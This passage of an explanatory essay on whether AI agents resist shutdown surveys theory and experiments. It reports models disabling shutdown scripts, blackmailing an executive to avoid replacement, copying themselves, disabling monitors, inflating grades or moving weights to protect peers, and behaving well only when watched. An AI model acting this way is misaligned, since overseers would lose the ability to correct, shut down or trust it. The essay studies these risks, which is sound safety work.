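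Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't support this claim because the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. An agent could avoid shutdown in order to benefit people or save whales. This is a serious gap in an argument for catastrophe, but it doesn't refute the claim about shutdown.

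Two of his other objections do affect that claim. In the first, he replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around, perhaps counting sheep, but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine permanent states, there are three others, and each state's value is drawn independently, the best state will be in Dreamland in nine cases out of 12. So either designers can solve the problem by adding more harmless states, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same, in which case the number of states was a poor guide all along.

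The second answer seems right. If all nine dream states share one reward, the chance that Dreamland is best falls back to one in four. But the same question applies to the running states. A controller whose goal is only about whether the field is dry doesn't distinguish between a thousand ways of keeping it dry. We should count only the futures that differ in ways the agent's goal takes into account, and a diagram of the environment doesn't show which ones those are.

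Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him more dangerous. Similarly, if an agent learned its values from reasonably good training, its acceptance of shutdown isn't just luck.

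Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers this objection, because it covers only goals that fit the training. But they assume that training picks among those goals at random, which Thorstad doubts. He expects systems trained on a large part of human knowledge to generalise much better than an agent trained on one small game. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of how a model would act, though. In Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, GPT-4o often attacked its neighbour when there was no food.

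### An argument about survival itself

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow questions the thesis by considering an agent whose desires are picked at random. He finds that the agent would be biased towards some choices, though not certain to make them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his conclusions that the agent tends to preserve its desires and to prefer choices that give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, and would give no better than even odds that the agent acts to promote its own survival.

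An agent with random desires may prefer a world without itself. If it must choose between one known future in which it survives and one in which it doesn't, it is equally likely to prefer either, as it was with a single running state. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. For example, a controller that drives the farmer away loses the person who can repair it.

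In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that, under his assumptions, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival than shutdown. He compares situations by the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. An agent that has been shut down can no longer influence anything, so only one set of probabilities is left. An agent that survives could get that same set by doing nothing, and it usually has other options as well. Suppose a field has a 60% chance of staying dry if its controller is off, while a running controller can set that chance anywhere from 10% to 95%. The controller does better by staying on whether it wants the field dry or wet. In cases like this one, an agent with random goals will almost certainly choose survival.

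Tarsney concedes that this requires some idealisation. A controller that stays on and does nothing isn't always equivalent to one that is off. For example, if the farmer can install a better machine only when the old one is off, shutdown makes a future possible that idling rules out.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes two outcomes and dislikes the third prefers the first situation, because it can avoid the bad outcome for certain. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of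 getting that outcome is 3/5 instead of 1/2. So even if we know that an agent will seek power, we may not know which of two positions it will choose. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, because that would serve nearly any goal. He doesn't argue that real AI systems have random goals.

### A goal that takes time

Clark avoids counting goals altogether. Suppose an agent's goal needs it to keep operating for some time. Let X be how well the agent expects to do if nobody interferes, v the probability that people intervene, and L the average loss when they do. It can then expect

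X − vL,

which rises as v falls. The goal therefore supplies a motive to make intervention less likely, whatever the goal's content and however designers arrived at it. Gallow's doubts about how to pick desires at random don't affect this.

The claim can be this general only because it assumes a set of conditions, and Clark accepts that these conditions make it nearly true by definition. One condition is that the goal needs the agent to keep running. If the controller can open a valve once and let gravity drain the field over the next week, the goal doesn't meet this condition, because the controller isn't needed after the first minute. The conditions also exclude goals that an agent can hand over to someone else.

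Another condition is that the agent sees no benefit in being corrected. Suppose the farmer's intervention adds 60 dry hours when he is mistaken and prevents 100 when the controller is mistaken. The controller then benefits from his interventions on average if more than 37.5% of them are justified. It can expect this benefit even if it is sure of its goal, as long as it expects to make mistakes the farmer would catch. The off-switch game, a model of an agent that is unsure what its owner wants, builds on a similar idea. Clark's argument also shows only which way the agent would want to change v. Whether the agent actually reduces v depends on what it would have to give up to do so.

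Clark argues that a kind goal doesn't remove the motive for self-preservation either. An agent that wants people to flourish has no reason to destroy them, but only a few people can switch it off. If the controller cares about the whole village, it may decide that the benefit of uninterrupted drainage outweighs the harm of misleading one farmer. It could also make itself indispensable without harming anyone. Clark's conclusion doesn't follow if the agent counts people's informed control over it as part of their welfare, or treats deceiving an overseer as forbidden rather than as a harm to weigh against the benefits.

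### Where the two kinds of agent part ways

An instrumentally self-preserving agent has a reason to stay on only while running serves its goal better than stopping. An agent with a survival reward loses that reward whenever it stops. To compare them, we can give one controller the goal of getting as many dry hours as possible over the next 1,000 hours, and give another a reward of 1 for each hour it runs.

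| Situation | Dry hours if the controller stays on | Dry hours if it switches off | Controller that wants a dry field | Controller paid by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished, because a new dyke keeps the field dry | 1,000 | 1,000 | Has no reason to resist | Has a reason to resist |
| A better controller is ready to take over | 950 | 990 | Has a reason to hand over | Has a reason to resist |
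| Builders can repair a leaking dyke only while the controller is off | 700 | 980 | Has a reason to switch itself off | Has a reason to resist |

Only the controller rewarded by the hour has a reason to resist shutdown in all three situations. In the third, the other controller might even try to get itself shut down, for example by making a noise until the farmer comes to switch it off.

The instrumental agent's behaviour depends on what it believes, so it can still resist when it shouldn't. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that the new dyke will fail and that it could then save 400 dry hours. By its estimate, staying on saves eight dry hours on average, so it will stay on if running has no downside. It will also block a better controller if it overestimates how well it pumps, or suspects that the farmer will use the new one to grow rice.

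The difference between the two kinds of agent disappears if the engineer rewards the controller for each dry hour but counts only the hours when it is on, as with the vacuum cleaner that always left some of the floor dirty. A controller that learns to maximise that total would resist in all three situations.

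## Do language models interfere with being shut down?

An agent whose only goal is to finish a task has a reason to resist being shut down before the task is done, but not after. Researchers have tested whether language models follow this pattern. In most of these experiments, researchers give a model evidence that someone is about to shut it down or replace it, then count how often it interferes.

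### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, ran the best-known test. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it stopped the script from working and went on to answer more problems.

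In the first trials, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. When o3's instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it resisted in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models nearly always let the shutdown script run.

The Palisade team (Schlatter and colleagues) later tested 13 models. Thorstad (2026) summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A user message telling them to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the message told it to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction".

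*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, about 90% under a strongly worded instruction. Palisade put its instructions sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). This may explain the difference.

Thorstad doesn't find the high rates surprising. The models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. In the inequality h(p − q) > c, the chance h of a preventable shutdown was close to 1, and nobody had told the models of any drawback to preventing it. An order to accept shutdown adds to c if the model gives weight to orders. On this reading, o3 and GPT-5 gave the order more weight than the maths problems, while Grok 4 usually didn't until the researchers stated explicitly which took priority.

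One of Palisade's findings fits this explanation less easily. According to TRT World, the models resisted more often when a message told them that they would never run again after the shutdown, though the maths problems are just as unfinished either way. But a model that expects to run again might also expect to finish the problems later, so this result can be explained without a wish to survive.

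### A dispute about unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, argue that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. The two Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect problems until it received the message "Done" and then submit all its answers. If it was shut down before then, it could submit nothing.

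Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. They counted Gemini as complying only if its next action was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown. If it tried to save its work or looked around first, that counted as a failure, even if it complied a moment later.

| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
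| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs.

The researchers read the reasoning Gemini wrote before it acted. When Gemini did not comply with the instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning always included a statement that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, most players will assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

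The last row of the table is the best evidence that the unfinished task matters. An agent that valued running for its own sake would still have a reason to resist after handing in its answers, but none of the three models resisted. With no failures in 1,000 runs, we can be about 95% confident that Gemini's true failure rate in that version is below 0.3%.

The other results are harder to interpret. The clearer instruction gave shutdown priority, but it also told Gemini how to comply, because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, as if that were how to accept shutdown. So some of the earlier failures were misunderstandings, and we can't tell how much each change helped. The researchers added the threat of being wiped only to a version in which Gemini already complied every time. That result shows that a clear order outweighs any preference Gemini has for staying on, but it doesn't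 rule out such a preference. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that Gemini may have a mild one, which this environment is too noisy to measure.

Palisade had tried its own clearer instructions and found that some models still resisted shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's wording in their own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs, so the two groups agree on the facts. Palisade's researchers also say that they never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive and that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. They argue that researchers can easily find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, so how hard they had to search for one that produces it matters more. They say that this behaviour appeared on about their second attempt.

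### Does it matter if the motive is the task?

Commenters on the DeepMind post argued about what follows if the models were only trying to finish their task. One replied that instrumental convergence predicts that models would resist shutdown for this reason. A model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive if, in each new session, it works out that staying on will help with its task. Clearer instructions would stop it from blocking its shutdown, but wouldn't stop it from taking other unwanted steps that help with the task.

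A defender of the post distinguished two reasons a model might protect itself. Shutdown might prevent the specific task it was just given, or training might have made it inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. An operator can deal with the first by telling the model that shutdown always takes priority, but this wouldn't reliably work for the second.

The main question is whether people can reliably set a model's goals and limits in ordinary language. If they can, careful drafting should resolve the narrow case. There is reason to doubt that they can, because Grok 4 resisted shutdown in about seven runs out of ten despite two fairly clear instructions, and an operator can't know in advance which wording will be strong enough. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that nobody can be sure their instructions cover every situation a model may meet. They regard this as a risk of accidents,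 in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

Another reader pointed out that the task came from the prompt, where a later sentence could overrule it, and suggested testing a goal that developers had fine-tuned into the model. A model with such a goal might resist shutdown even if its instructions didn't conflict. A defender of the post agreed that he would expect stronger resistance in that case.

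### A robot dog and a red button

Thorstad thinks these tests offer little support for the claim that advanced AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Palisade's test involved no serious harm and consisted of one task, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one of the 13 models. He adds that Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance by telling models how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

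These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from experiments with maths problems. They matter less for the narrower question of whether a model will interfere with its off switch when it hasn't been told not to, since three leading models did so in about nine runs out of ten.

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room, which the model could see through the dog's camera. Pressing a red button in the room labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" would shut the robot down at its next action. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Instructing the model to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

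Ten trials are too few to show that the model resisted shutdown less often with a real robot. If its true rate of resistance were 52%, it would still resist in three or fewer of ten trials about one time in seven. The patrol also gives the model a reason to stay on, as the maths problems did. A patrol has no natural end, so a shutdown at any point would interrupt it.

### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

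In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

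The researchers deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal, so the blackmail rates don't show how often a model would choose blackmail if it had better options. Telling models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

In the scenario, the model had two possible motives for blackmail, since the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and another system was going to replace it. Anthropic also ran a version without the conflict, in which the model had no explicit goal and an email said that its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. An agent that cares only about the work should let the replacement take over, as the controller that wants a dry field does when a better controller is ready. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

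The models' written reasoning varied. Some didn't consider the new system in any detail and concluded that shutting them down must be bad because they had been good for the company. Others questioned whether the new system had the same priorities, or whether the executive could be trusted, given his affair. Some wrote sentences such as "Self-preservation is critical" or cited ethical rules that nobody had given them. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the scenario, but thought it was probably a combination.

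In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers also found that companies hardly ever use such language in their prompts.

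The DeepMind finding is hard to reconcile with the blackmail in Anthropic's version without a goal. The models and scenarios may have differed importantly, or developers may have trained the behaviour out of newer models. The finding fits Palisade's results better, since in both cases resistance depended heavily on how much the prompt emphasised the task.

In earlier tests by Apollo Research, prompt wording also affected how OpenAI's o1 model behaved. OpenAI published o1's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, alongside the tests in December 2024. When o1 had a strongly worded goal and found messages about its upcoming replacement, it tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5% of tests when the prompt stressed its goal, and in less than 1% when the prompt didn't.

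### Stories about hostile machines

In May 2026 Anthropic offered another explanation for the blackmail, that the models had learned it from internet text portraying AI as hostile and determined to preserve itself. On this view, a model given a scenario with a scheming executive and a shutdown at five o'clock matches it to those stories and continues it in the same way.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that in a follow-up study, *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic trained Claude on many examples of AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. This gives some support to the idea that stories about hostile AI caused the behaviour, since we would then expect better stories to reduce it. But training on good conduct could also suppress blackmail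 that came from instrumental reasoning, so the improvement doesn't establish the cause.

Anthropic found four other kinds of worrying behaviour in high-risk tests of AI agents. The agents secretly tampered with code, helped a user commit fraud, altered transcripts in ways that would bias later decisions, and encouraged a user to share private information. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* takes this as a sign that the motive behind the blackmail persists and leads to other behaviour. That is possible, but helping with fraud doesn't obviously keep a model running, and the four behaviours may have separate causes.

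*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* adds evidence that training text can produce self-preservation in a model. In one set of the paper's training answers, the model spoke of its own stake in continuing to run. Another set left out this stake but kept the practical arguments, such as the loss of accumulated context. Models trained on the first set showed the strongest self-preservation in later conversations, so a model can learn more from such text than just a list of practical reasons to keep it. This doesn't show that the stories in ordinary training data are common or influential enough to have caused the blackmail.

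To separate imitation from instrumental reasoning, researchers could keep the scene and wording the same and change only whether staying on helps with the task. A model that reasons about its task should stop resisting when a shutdown would help, while one that is continuing a familiar story should resist about as often as before. Existing tests come close but change too much at once. Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the conflict between shutdown and the task by moving the shutdown to the end, which also made it less dramatic. Anthropic removed the conflict but kept the scene dramatic, and most models still used blackmail, which favours the imitation explanation. However, some of them didn't believe the conflict was gone.

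Testing models with unfamiliar threats would also help show whether they resist shutdown because of stories in their training data. Suppose a model can keep running only if a clerk renews an obscure software licence, and nothing in the prompt mentions shutdown, replacement or danger. Few stories describe such a situation, so a model that tried to get the licence renewed would probably have worked out for itself that it needed the licence. The most direct test would be to train two models in the same way, except that one never sees fiction or commentary about hostile AI. If both resisted shutdown equally often, that material could not be the main cause.

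*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model judges the replacement of an AI system differently when it plays the system being replaced. The model sees test scores for a system in use and for a candidate that performs better, and has to say whether to keep the current system. It answers once as the current system and once as the candidate. It also answers as a neutral judge, to show whether the decision is difficult for reasons unrelated to the role. If the model recommends the replacement as the candidate but opposes it as the current system, its role has affected its judgement, because the scores are the same.

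This method can detect a bias even if the model gives good reasons for each answer. But it can't identify the source of the bias, since a model imitating a human employee defending his job would give the same pair of answers. It also measures only the model's advice, and a model that argues for itself may still accept the decision.

### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models often interfere when someone shuts down a different model. Models that resisted shutdown only to finish their own tasks or save themselves should have no reason to do this. The researchers tested eight models: Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), GLM 4.7 (Z.ai), Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) and DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek).

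In these scenarios, set at a fictional AI company, the model under test had to grade the work of another model, called the peer, or manage the server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The peer had done badly enough that an honest grade would lead to its shutdown. The model under test had no instruction to protect the peer. It learned only about their past work together, summarised in a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

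All the models protected their peers to some extent, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, moving the peer's weights to another server, or behaving properly only when they thought someone was monitoring them. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. When the researchers repeated the weight-moving scenarios with two software tools that companies use to run agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently moved the weights.

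Self-preservation is a poor explanation for a model protecting a peer from shutdown. The model's own operation was not at stake, and its task was to grade honestly or manage files, so protecting the peer made it do the task worse. In the inequality, p and q are equal, because the peer's shutdown doesn't change how well the model can do its own work. Expecting a cooperative peer to be useful later would not explain why all the models in Kahn's account also protected uncooperative peers, though less often.

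*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a replication that makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation as well. The researchers kept the working history the same but replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected people and AI systems. The models may have learned from human writing to be lenient with colleagues, or safety training may have given them a concept of harm so broad that it includes dismissing anyone or anything. Potter and colleagues mention similar possibilities, along with role-playing and a genuine motive to preserve peers. Dawn Song, who led their research, told Fortune that the team doesn't know why the models behave this way.

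The replication repeated the main experiments on five models, with 50 runs per condition. In most scenarios it confirmed that models protect cooperative peers more, but it did not confirm the size of the difference. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged, so Google may have changed the model in the meantime. The 99.7% figure may therefore no longer describe the model customers use.

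When the researchers let the models reason for longer, Gemini 3 Flash protected peers more, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protected them less. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged that its action conflicted with the instructions and gave a justification, so it wasn't simply confused about them. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected peers more than larger ones, so the behaviour doesn't seem to require great ability.

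The researchers also followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training after it had learned to use tools. Its total for the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But the part from moving weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the part from behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for moved weights would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem. This is only one small model, though, and larger ones may develop differently.

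These studies also make the earlier tests harder to interpret. A model that is reluctant to let anyone be dismissed will also resist its own replacement, and we can't distinguish that reluctance from a drive to survive with a test that threatens only the model itself. Potter and colleagues found that most models protected themselves more when they knew a peer existed. On average, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Flash were shut down. If these models had a strong drive to survive, we would expect them to protect themselves when they were alone too.

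### Agents with nothing else to do

In autumn 2026, Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart and other researchers at Stuttgart and Oxford reported a similar result for groups of agents. The German trade site etailment, in *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), says that agents based on 17 models sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. By etailment's account the agents were protecting a partner, although the Stuttgarter Zeitung headline *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) says they sabotaged their own shutdown.

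The researchers asked the agents only to explore their environment and gave them no task that a shutdown could interrupt. This rules out the explanation that Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave for Palisade's results. Sabotage was more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced sabotage but didn't eliminate it.

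Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped the sabotage almost completely. This is consistent with Palisade's finding that having a task made models resist, because Palisade's maths problems depended on preventing the shutdown and this task did not. When the researchers gave agents a task that triggered the shutdown, sabotage increased again. An agent with nothing to do but explore may treat the most striking thing it finds, a partner about to be shut down, as the thing it is supposed to deal with. Gemini's suspicion that the shutdown notice was the real puzzle would be a similar mistake.

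The agents' language also suggests that human writing plays a role in their behaviour. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *ИИ иска право на самозащита* ("AI wants a right to self-defence") that one agent described a shutdown as attempted murder because the other system would lose data connected with its identity and memory. Some agents discussed how to avoid setting off warnings. The researchers stress that none of this means the systems are conscious.

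Sabotage also fell considerably across the models when the environment presented shutdown as routine. A model that responds to the meaning people usually attach to a scene would react to this change, while a planner would have no reason to if the consequences were the same. But "routine" may also suggest that someone will restart the agent, which would matter to a planner, so the researchers would need to state in both versions whether the shutdown is permanent.

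### From experiments to real use

There is much less evidence from ordinary use. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not seen agentic misalignment in actual deployments of Claude. The same article describes a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, or about four in every thousand, where a system acted against its users' intentions or did something deceptive or covert. These cases cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the rate of shutdown resistance must be lower unless the study missed cases.

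Low rates in ordinary conversations are also weak evidence about agents that have access to other computers. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one agent that reasoned it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. It also mentions a report by the UK AI Security Institute that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs. If agents can coordinate like this, shutting one down may not stop what the group is doing, even if none of them resists.

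## How side-effect penalties bear on self-preservation

Clear instructions stopped most of the language models in the shutdown tests from interfering, but someone had to think of writing them. Researchers have also looked for a restraint that would work even if the designers never thought about the off switch. One candidate is an impact penalty, which reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes its environment, by some measure. Disabling an off switch is a change that the task doesn't require, so the penalty might prevent it.

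### What a reward function leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the problem that these penalties address. A reward function usually covers only a small part of the environment, such as where a robot puts a box, so the agent is indifferent to everything else and may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. If a vase stands on the shortest route, a robot rewarded for arriving sooner will knock it over. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would also need penalties for scratching furniture and injuring people, and they would probably forget something.

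Amodei and colleagues proposed more general remedies. Designers could penalize every change to the environment, or have agents learn from many tasks which changes to avoid, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Designers could also penalize influence, to keep an agent out of positions from which it could easily do damage. Amodei and colleagues added that an agent doesn't need to avoid side effects that everyone likes.

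A side-effect penalty that measures only the amount of change could discourage the pump controller from preserving itself in useful ways, such as building an earth bank against storms, as well as in harmful ways, such as locking the farmer out.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built test worlds for problems like these, each a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent receives a reward, but the researchers judge the agent by a hidden score that also covers safety. In one world, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its path crosses a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can turn the interruption off by detouring over a button. An interrupted run earns a reward of about −100, so the detour raises the agent's average reward.

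The researchers trained two standard algorithms in this world, A2C, which learned to press the button, and Rainbow, which ignored it. When an interruption overrode Rainbow's choice, Rainbow learned from the forced action, so interruptions never counted against the decision to walk on.

In another world, a box is in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out, and a slightly longer route avoids this. Both algorithms learned to take the shortest route. Leike and colleagues had expected such failures, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding side effects.

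### Choosing a baseline

To measure how much an agent has changed, designers need something to compare the result with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate this baseline from the measure of how far the agent has departed from it. If r is the task reward, s the current state and s′ the baseline state, the agent receives

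r − β · d(s; s′),

where d is the measure of deviation and β sets how much it counts. An agent can still cause changes that its task needs. Walking round a vase costs a robot a few seconds, while a robot that won't break eggs can't make an omelette at all. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of the shortcut but not the benefit of the omelette.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to prevent other people's changes too, which is called interference. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Without a penalty, the agent usually walked to its goal and left the dish alone. With two of the three measures they tried, a starting-state penalty made the agent take the dish off the belt,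 because eating the sushi is irreversible. This agent resembles the ones rewarded for keeping their surroundings orderly, although its designers only wanted it to be careful.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi. But this baseline causes another problem, called offsetting. In a second test, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had not acted, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. With several of the measures, the agent learned to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

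A pump controller with this baseline could drain the field, collect its reward and then open the sluice gate, because the field would still be wet if the controller had never acted. The penalty meant to make it cautious would then have the same result as the hourly reward.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for a change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. Designers then have to allow for delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole, so the comparison has to extend to the point where the vase would break.

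The baseline also depends on what happens when an agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats looks harmless by comparison.

### Choosing a measure of change

One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. In the box world, this measure failed with all three baselines. Pushing the box anywhere made the exact starting position unreachable, so the agent had no reason to keep the box out of the corner.

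Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts how many situations the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) The deviation is the average loss over all N states y:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Once a box is in a corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. The agent therefore learned to take the longer route, which left the box where it could still be moved.

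This formula counts only losses, so disabling an off switch can go unpenalized. Suppose the pump controller can be in nine running states or one off state, and the farmer is about to switch it off. If the controller does nothing, it can reach only the off state. If it disables the farmer's switch, it can reach all nine running states and can still switch itself off. It has lost nothing, so the penalty is 0. If the formula also counted gains, the penalty would be 9/10.

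### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a penalty that does apply to gains, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent estimates how much of each reward it could collect, without ever collecting any, and is penalized if its actions change those amounts.

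Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for that reward. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

added up over all the auxiliary rewards. The size of these values is arbitrary, so the agent divides the penalty by scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total it could get after doing nothing. Its reward is then

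R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the task reward and λ determines how cautious the agent is.

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and after doing nothing the controller could earn 40 of the first and 60 of the second. If it sends floodwater onto a neighbour's land, it could earn 30 and 75 instead. These amounts differ by 10 and 15, so the penalty before scaling is 25. The scale is 100, the sum of what the controller could earn after doing nothing. With λ = 0.67, flooding the neighbour lowers the controller's reward by 0.67 × 25/100, or about 0.17.

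Turner and colleagues argue that random rewards can protect things people value because many goals depend on the same things. Spilling paint in a factory, for example, makes it harder to do any task that needs a clean floor, and wrecking a machine affects everything the machine could have made. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one when its designers correct its reward. In one of their tests, five random rewards were enough.

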